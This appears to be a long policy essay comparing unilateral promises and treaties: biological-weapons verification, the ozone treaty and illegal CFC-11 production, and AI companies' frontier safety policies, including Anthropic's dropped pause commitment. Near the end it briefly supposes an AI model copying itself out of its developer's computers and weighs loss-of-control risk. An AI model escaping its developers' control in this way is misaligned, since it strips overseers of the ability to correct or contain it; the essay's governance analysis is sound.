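Much of the equipment that can make biological weapons also makes vaccines, medicines and food products, and hospitals and universities study the same organisms that weapons scientists do. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has and ask where any missing uranium went. This works badly for organisms because they multiply, so a small sample can replace a destroyed stock. A weapons laboratory can also be small, and it leaves little in the air for outsiders to detect, unlike a factory that makes ozone-destroying gases.

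Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 1,000 suitable sites and one of them hides weapons work. Inspectors visit 50 sites a year at random and have a 50% chance of recognising the weapons site if they visit it. They would have a 2.5% chance of finding it in any year and about a 22% chance over ten years. If they also wrongly suspect 2% of the other sites they visit, they would raise about ten false alarms over those ten years.

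Inspectors do much better when they know where to look. If a defector's tip makes it 20% likely that a violation is taking place at a particular site, a single visit there has a 10% chance of exposing it, four times the chance from a year of random visits. A defector also helped expose Iraq's programme. United Nations inspectors had sweeping powers there after the Gulf War of 1991, but Iraq still hid its biological weapons for four years. It admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995, after the inspectors had gathered strong evidence, and revealed much more in August when a senior official defected.

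A small group can also try to make such weapons without any government's involvement. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but caused no known deaths. It turned to nerve gas, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Japan had joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1982 and had kept its word. The treaty obliges members to forbid such work on their territory, but a government's promise not to make these weapons itself doesn't stop a group whose plans it doesn't know about.

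A state's promise to renounce biological weapons also does not remove the danger from people inside permitted programmes. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. He killed himself before any trial, and some experts still doubt the case against him.

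### The protocol that failed

In 1995, after the revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq, the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition that would have given the treaty the inspectors it lacked. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new international organisation would have visited some of these at random, asked questions about unclear declarations, and investigated suspected violations.

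The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that further changes to the text wouldn't help. The American government argued that a country that cheated would leave its secret laboratory off the list, so inspectors would spend their time at honest sites and their clean reports could give false confidence. It also argued that the visits would put American drug companies' trade secrets at risk and might reveal which diseases the country's defences couldn't handle. The United States had far more sites to declare than most members, so it would have borne much of the burden.

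Supporters of the protocol, who included most of America's European allies, agreed that it wouldn't catch every cheat, but they wanted to make cheating harder and riskier. A cheating government would have to keep its weapons work away from every declared site, and any mismatch between its declaration and other intelligence would give inspectors a reason to ask questions. Supporters also pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which inspectors visit private chemical plants while protecting their trade secrets. Some complained that American negotiators had helped weaken the draft before rejecting it as too weak.

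The American argument was strong on random visits, but the Soviet programme had been too large to hide easily. Under the protocol, nearly 50 institutes with tens of thousands of staff would have had to declare themselves or explain why they hadn't, and investigators could have asked to visit Sverdlovsk within weeks of the outbreak. Moscow might have refused, as it later refused to open its military laboratories, but refusing would have looked more suspicious than blaming the outbreak on contaminated meat. The protocol would probably have been much less useful against a programme with one laboratory and 20 staff.

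Inspections can help an honest country prove its innocence, although the debate in Washington was mostly about catching other countries cheating. The United States had been unable to prove its own innocence in 1972, and it had reason to want to again in September 2001, when *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret defensive projects. One project involved building and testing a copy of a Soviet germ bomb without its contents. American officials said the treaty allowed this work. Some arms-control experts thought at least one project had violated the treaty, and most agreed that the United States would have been alarmed to discover such work in another country.

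In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work, and asked the Security Council to investigate. Western governments called this disinformation, and only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The claim was baseless as far as anyone outside Russia could establish, but there was no standing inspectorate that could have visited the laboratories to check.

### The working group of 2022 to 2026

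The convention has no inspections, but in 1986 its members agreed to make annual declarations about their own laboratories and disease outbreaks, which nobody checks. The Soviet Union submitted them from the beginning, while its weapons programme was running. Participation has at least improved. CBW Events (2025) reports that 117 countries had made declarations for 2025, the sixth record in a row. More than 60 members still had not made one.

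In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years of deadlock. The group was meant to adopt its final report in December 2025 but ran out of time, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes the progress made during an extra week in February 2026 as modest.

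By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft. That figure overstates how close the group was to success, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional and lapses if the members don't adopt the whole report. Some delegates also refused to confirm in the main hall passages they had accepted in private meetings. The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, adjourned the first day early and told delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted "to be serious".

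The disputes included who should pay for scientific cooperation, whether members may restrict exports to one another, and whether any future verification measures should be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the words "legally binding", and India wanted any measures to apply equally to everyone. Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions too, while the great majority of delegations broadly supported it. Because the group works by consensus, any member can block the result.

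The draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to promote cooperation, but it would leave verification to a further working group, so adopting it would not start laboratory inspections. This is less than the members nearly had in 2001. It could still be useful, because the treaty has never had a permanent body that could work out which checks are feasible, and biology has changed a great deal in 25 years. The chairman mentioned recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not found in nature.

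The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, told the session by video that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The members will hold their next full review of the treaty in 2027, and the following one is due in 2032.

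## The ozone treaty

The Soviet Union enlarged its germ-weapons programme after the United States gave up its own. Early one-sided promises about ozone-destroying gases turned out better, because nearly every country eventually made the same promise and most have kept it.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light.

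### Bans on spray cans

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974, 13 years before governments agreed on a treaty. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the company that made Johnson Wax took CFCs out of its products in 1975. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. Spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and the country made nearly half of the world's supply, so the boycott and the ban together removed about a quarter of world output.

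Sweden, Canada and Norway passed similar bans, but they used few CFCs to begin with. In 1980 the European Community told its members to cut aerosol use by 30% from the 1976 level and not to add production capacity. Neither step required much, because aerosol use had already fallen most of the way and European factories had plenty of spare capacity. The American ban wasn't very hard to comply with either, since butane and similar propellants cost less than CFCs.

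The main manufacturers' output of the two most common CFCs fell from about 810,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 600,000 in 1982. By 1987 it was back to about 800,000, as people bought more refrigerators, air-conditioned cars and foam insulation. Electronics companies were also using more and more of a third CFC to clean circuit boards.

Without the bans and the boycott, CFC output in 1987 would probably have been far higher. Most of the growth in other uses would have happened anyway, because people would have wanted refrigerators whether or not their deodorant contained CFCs, though spare capacity may have made the gases a little cheaper for other buyers. But a promise about one use of CFCs did not restrain the others.

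The bans also did little at first to persuade other governments. When treaty talks began in the early 1980s, each side proposed what it had already done. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, while the European Community wanted a limit on production capacity.

The American ban did have an indirect influence. American producers feared that their government would restrict them again while European competitors carried on as before. In 1986 their lobby group endorsed international limits. By then British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, a severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring, which made further regulation much more likely.

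### DuPont's two promises

In 1975 DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, pledged in newspaper advertisements that it was "prepared to stop production" if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. DuPont would decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough, much as OpenAI would later decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to assist. DuPont spent several years looking for substitutes but shelved most of that research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986.

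In February 1988 three American senators reminded DuPont of its promise. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

DuPont's announcement did not cut production immediately. The treaty, signed the previous September, already required rich countries to halve their production by the end of the 1990s. If DuPont would have halved its output anyway, its promise added only a cut of the other half, about an eighth of world production, over a decade or so.

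Its influence was probably larger. Other producers found it harder to argue that the world couldn't manage without CFCs once the biggest producer had said it could. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. But the same scientific findings were also pushing governments and companies toward a phase-out, so we can't tell how much DuPont contributed.

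DuPont's 1975 pledge seems to have mattered less than the evidence. The senators quoted it, but DuPont still refused their request and changed its mind only after the NASA panel reported. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the treaty had created a market for substitutes that DuPont hoped to sell.

### How the treaty works

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the original 1987 text. According to its preamble, some countries had already taken "precautionary measures" of their own. Members had to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from 1993 and 50% below it from 1998. They had to limit production on nearly the same schedule. A separate rule froze the use of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

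The treaty could not start until at least 11 members had ratified it and they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Because this minimum-participation rule counted consumption as well as countries, small users alone could not bring the treaty into force. The United States and the European Community each used nearly a third of the total, so in practice the treaty needed both. The United States ratified in April 1988. Most of the Community's members did so on 16 December, and the treaty came into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest possible date.

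Members then had a year to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-members. They also had to draw up a list of products containing the gases, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-members too. The treaty restricted exports less directly. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 10 of them to a non-member would have to count all 100 as its own consumption, which left less for its customers at home.

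A country outside the treaty could avoid the import bans by showing that it complied with the treaty's limits anyway. A country that joined late immediately had to meet the limits that applied to the founding members at that time, so it gained little by waiting.

Poorer countries got more time and, later, money. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the gases per person could delay its cuts by ten years. The 1987 text promised help with substitutes but set up no fund. In London in 1990, members agreed to create one. It pays the extra cost of switching, for instance when a refrigerator factory has to buy new equipment. In Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

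Every member must report its production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of each year. If the figures show a breach, or a government admits that it can't meet a deadline, the case goes to a ten-member committee, which usually asks for a plan with dates. The full membership can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member.

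Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it said that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other members restricted its exports and tied foreign aid to a timetable, and Russia objected to the restrictions. Donors then paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000, about five years late. Under this procedure, a government accused of breaking the treaty has some reason to admit it, because the usual response to an admission is a plan and some money.

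Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on gases that the treaty already covers. Under the 1987 text, that majority had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. Under an amendment agreed in 1990, it must instead include a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the other countries that vote. The new limits bind all members, including those that voted against them. The working group on biological weapons, by contrast, needs every delegation's consent even to adopt a report.

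### Why nearly everyone joined

Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty. In an interview with Gorecki (2019), Scott Barrett argues that this happened because the treaty made trade in CFCs depend on membership. He thinks countries are bad at voluntary cooperation, which amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, but good at coordination, which resembles an assurance game. In his view, the trade ban turned the problem from one of voluntary cooperation into one of coordination.

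Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining costs a country 10, and staying out costs it 2 in lost trade for every 10% of the world market that members account for. When members account for 30% of the market, staying out costs 6, so the country stays out. At 50%, the two costs are equal. At the two-thirds required for the treaty to start, staying out costs over 13, so the country joins. On these numbers, most of the remaining countries already had a selfish reason to sign by the time the trade ban applied. The ban also prevented the usual form of replacement, in which a company moves its CFC factory to a non-member and sells the gas back to members.

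Some countries behaved as this argument predicts. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992. Taiwan, which could not join because most governments don't recognise it as a state, followed the rules anyway to keep its access to members' markets. China's and India's decisions to join are harder to explain by trade alone, because both had big home markets and could make their own CFCs. They joined only after the members had agreed to set up the fund.

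Rabe (2026) offers a rival account that stresses divisions within industry. Some firms, including large American ones, were already patenting the next generation of chemicals, and they saw that the treaty's mix of trade restrictions and subsidies would help them sell those chemicals around the world. On this view, governments were able to agree because powerful companies stood to gain.

The costs and benefits also made agreement unusually easy for rich countries. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the long-term value to Americans of protecting the ozone layer, which came mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths.

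| Who makes the cuts | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All the treaty's members | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

These estimates imply that the United States should have cut its CFCs even if no other country did. About 38% of the possible benefit came directly from its own cuts, and the rest depended on others. This is very different from a prisoner's dilemma, and it means the American government needed no trade threat to persuade it. The estimates depend on how one values a life and on guesses about the distant future, but the benefits are so large that even big errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

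The two accounts explain different countries' behaviour. Low costs and industrial interests explain why the United States led, and probably why Europe eventually agreed. Trade restrictions and money better explain why countries with less to gain also joined. The treaty is also part of the reason substitutes became cheap. In 1987 many of them weren't yet sold in large amounts, and some cost several times as much as CFCs. Companies had little reason to build factories for them until governments promised to restrict the old chemicals.

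### Climate promises without the trade rules

Efforts to limit climate change began at almost the same time, which makes them a useful comparison. In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed that the world cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target, and none did. World emissions had risen by 32% by 2004.

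Conditional offers did no better. In 1992 the European Community offered to introduce a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto climate conference of 1997 it offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others matched it, but it ended up agreeing to 8%. In 2007 the European Union promised a 20% cut by 2020, or 30% if other industrialised countries made the same promise. It beat the 20% target comfortably, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions, but the other countries never made the matching promise.

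Barrett's explanation is that cutting emissions is expensive and each country gets only a small share of the benefit. Trade penalties might change that, but they would be much harder to apply. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but almost every product takes some fossil fuel to make, and identical products may take very different amounts. Barrett also doubts that countries would carry out threats broad enough to work, since blocking a large part of world trade would hurt them too.

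The early bans on CFC aerosols were followed by a treaty that penalised countries that didn't join, paid poorer members and covered products that people could replace. The bans therefore don't show that one-sided restraint generally spreads. Other countries usually didn't follow a good example when they had none of these reasons to.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The treaty banned almost all production of CFCs worldwide from 2010, and members reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, from about 2006. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The team estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25%. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but the team found no good reason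 why it would suddenly leak so much more, so new production was the more likely explanation.

The calculation is a matter of bookkeeping. Sunlight destroys a fairly steady fraction of the gas each year, so

Emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total amount in the air

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of the gas, which is close to the true figure, and sunlight destroys 2% a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, somebody must have released the other 50,000. If it falls by only 35,000 the next year, emissions have risen to about 65,000. Scientists don't know the destruction rate exactly. At 1.8% a year, the two estimates would be 40,000 and 55,000. The rise is 15,000 either way, so a change in emissions is easier to establish than their level. Shifts in the winds that carry gas to and from the stratosphere can look like a change in emissions,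 and Montzka's team thought they accounted for part of the slowdown.

Finding the source required measurements closer to it. In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record spikes in the gas when the wind blows from polluted areas. They ran weather models backwards to trace the spikes. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was 40% to 60% of the global rise. The source of the rest was unclear because much of the world, including western China, was too far from any station for its emissions to be detected.

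The measurements could not show which factories were responsible. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to talk to Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheap. The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand foam companies and closed some illegal plants, but it found far too little to account for the emissions. It promised tougher penalties and more monitoring. The other treaty members never formally declared China in breach, and the Chinese government blamed criminals. As with the Japanese cult that tried to make germ weapons, the value of a state's promise was limited by its control over people on its territory.

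In February 2021 two further studies reported that the problem had largely gone away. World emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to the average for 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 below the average for 2014–2017. The treaty's science panel reviewed the episode in the World Meteorological Organization's *Report on the unexpected emissions of CFC-11* (2021). *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent air measurements of a related gas as evidence of a successful phase-out.

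Exposure probably contributed to the drop in CFC-11 emissions, but it may not fully explain it. In eastern China, emissions of two other chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before Montzka's team published anything.

### What air measurements miss

CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere and last for about 50 years, so a government can't hide the gas from a secret factory. Anyone with good instruments can measure the world total without asking permission. Germ-weapons inspectors have never had a comparable way to check for violations.

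But the method is slow. Emissions began to rise in about 2013, and the world learned of it in 2018. The method also measures releases, not production. Foam makers seal much of the gas into their products, where it may stay for decades. As a result, by 2020 the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock of gas that has not yet escaped. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the factories made.

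Monitoring coverage is another weakness, and it is getting worse. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. At Kigali, members discussed new stations for poorly covered regions, especially in the global South, but could not agree on terms for the countries that would host them. They also considered a persistent gap between the amount of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, that countries report and the amount scientists measure in the air. Even a clear measurement doesn't force members to act, and they responded to this gap by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more research.

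Measurements also don't help with emissions that the treaty allows. It exempts gases that factories use up in making other chemicals, because the negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) examine that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, they project leaks of 3.6% between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changes, which would delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. The exemption may well do more harm than the illegal CFC-11 did.

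### A slow recovery and a limited fraud

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The treaty's scientists publish a full assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The newest is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Its executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The summary updates the trends in ozone and the controlled gases. It also covers what would happen to the ozone layer if someone sprayed particles into the stratosphere to try to cool the planet, which a single country could do.

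The ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026). Weather then made ozone loss greater in 2026, but NOAA (2026) judges that the long-term recovery is still on track.

The CFC-11 fraud barely changed this outlook, because the harm follows the sum rule. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for seven years comes to about 90,000 tonnes, or roughly 1% of all the CFC-11 ever made. Even if the true figure was several times higher, the damage was proportional to what the illegal factories released, and everyone else's restraint kept its value. The damage will also fade, though slowly, since half of any CFC-11 released today will be gone in about 36 years. Other countries therefore had time to notice the problem, trace much of it and press for a remedy before it became serious. By contrast, if a laboratory secretly broke a promise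 about a contagious germ, a single escape could cause an epidemic before anyone found out.

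## AI companies' safety policies and whether rivals copied them

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if the evidence turned against them, but kept the right to judge that evidence itself. Since 2023, AI companies have made similar promises about dangerous models. Anthropic published the first, and within about two years eleven other companies had published something like it, though they adopted the promise to stop less consistently than the rest.

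### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set out a series of "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. As its models became more dangerous, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards before going further. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined until it knew more.

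Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. GovAI notes that the company could loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could also lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. That made the promise conditional on rivals' behaviour, though many people went on treating it as unilateral.

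The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company switched on its third-level safeguards, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters. That is the company's own account, but outsiders can at least test the filters by trying to get past them.

It is less clear that the policy bound Anthropic when a rule was inconvenient. Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard in the same month it had to meet it, so that the standard no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that the main danger at this level came from people misusing the public product. That may well be right, but a policy doesn't bind a company tightly if the company can redefine a standard when it has to meet it.

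### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI (2023) adopted its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, 90 days after Anthropic's policy. The framework limited a model's release or further development according to its level of risk. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China among them. By February 2025, 20 companies had signed.

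The 20 companies that signed each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to say what level of risk they considered intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The other eight, including IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, were not on METR's list. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for the French summit and finished it in August 2025, about three months after its own deadline. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, had never signed.

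Publishing a framework is much easier than stopping, because a company can describe its tests and appoint a safety committee without giving up any product it wants to sell. The Seoul text also let each company choose its own threshold, so a company could keep its word by setting the threshold very high. The students in the Vienna experiment did well when they all knew that each of them had to contribute 15 tokens, whereas the Seoul signatories each set a different threshold, often in words too vague to compare.

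Companies were also slow to keep an earlier promise that outsiders could check. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them hadn't yet given the British testing institute that access. Anthropic and OpenAI later signed agreements giving the American institute access to their models.

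### Scoring the White House promises

The most careful study of whether companies keep such promises covers an earlier set. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect models from theft and label AI-made images and audio, but none of the eight commitments was a promise to stop.

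Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question, 480 decisions in all. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

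| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was a little over 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. They averaged about 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

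A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made content partly because those that make no images or audio got the points automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

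We also can't tell from the scores whether signing changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises suited the first group's existing business better. If so, a company could score well without doing anything new. They recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it and what they would have done anyway.

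### What happens if a rival is careless

A promise to stop is worth most when it is hard to keep. For an AI company, that is usually when a rival is close behind, and the leading companies' policies address that situation directly.

| Policy | Promise to hold back | If a rival's safeguards are weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic may loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency" |
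| Anthropic, 2024 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards under certain conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Delay the most capable models if it has a clear lead or all close rivals are careful | Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay |

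OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can change its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that it doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the provision, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

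OpenAI reasons that a rival's dangerous release limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve, which is truer of some harms than others. If a terrorist can already get weapons advice from another company's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to give it. Loss of control is different, because each developer adds its own chance of disaster. Suppose a reckless rival has a 50% chance of causing one and OpenAI, by relaxing its safeguards, raises its own chance from 2% to 5%. The total risk rises from 51% to 52.5%. Without the rival it would rise by 3 points, so the rival's recklessness halves the risk OpenAI adds but doesn't justify adding it. If OpenAI applied its own condition honestly, it could rarely use the provision for this kind of risk.

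The requirement to stay safer than the rival limits a company only weakly. If every careful company had the same clause, they could all end up only slightly safer than the most careless developer.

Google DeepMind (2025) included a version of this in its February 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. So between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies that had started the practice wrote a broad exception for careless rivals. They may have copied it from one another, though each had the same commercial reason to want one.

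In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the policies control decisions inside one company but do little to coordinate several companies. He credits the companies with clear triggers and commitments to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. But in his view, the provision that lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival does relaxes commitments and does nothing to limit the harm. In an emergency, companies and governments would discuss their responses for the first time, or act without knowing how the others were likely to reason.

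His remedy is a public register of emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible crises, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but can't improve itself further. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and how much money they had set aside. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act.

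This would help with one weakness of conditional pledges, which is that nobody knows when another company's condition will apply. The bonds would make insincere plans costly, but somebody would still have to decide whether a trigger had occurred, and companies have found that hard even for their own models. Mengesha also expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

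### Anthropic withdraws the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also had practical reasons besides this weakest-link argument.

Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. It explains that they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived before the trials finished. The company took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same. No company acting alone could reach the highest level of security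 Anthropic had in mind, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, which apply only to models that could replace its whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their precautions before continuing.

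Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. Anthropic thinks such a race is likely enough to prepare for, and it is when a rival's restraint would matter most to everybody else. In that race, Anthropic could publish a report admitting that the risk from AI was high and continue on the grounds that its own contribution was small. If that argument played a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust would have to approve. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

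Anthropic has changed the level of safeguards it starts from, though some people think the change is small because the old pledge was already conditional. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, but it now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, which Anthropic expects to be often, the new policy favours going ahead, whereas the old one favoured caution.

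The revision also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its own threshold, whatever others did. The revised policy allows Anthropic to go ahead despite high risk on the grounds that others are adding to that risk too.

Critics mostly objected to the loss of trust. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He reports that some outsiders now consider all such commitments worthless. GovAI's reviewers regret losing the signal a pause would have sent. A company that stopped selling its best model would get governments' attention in a way that publishing a report on high risks alongside the model would not.

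The same reviewers came to support the change, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a promise it would break or explain away. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards.

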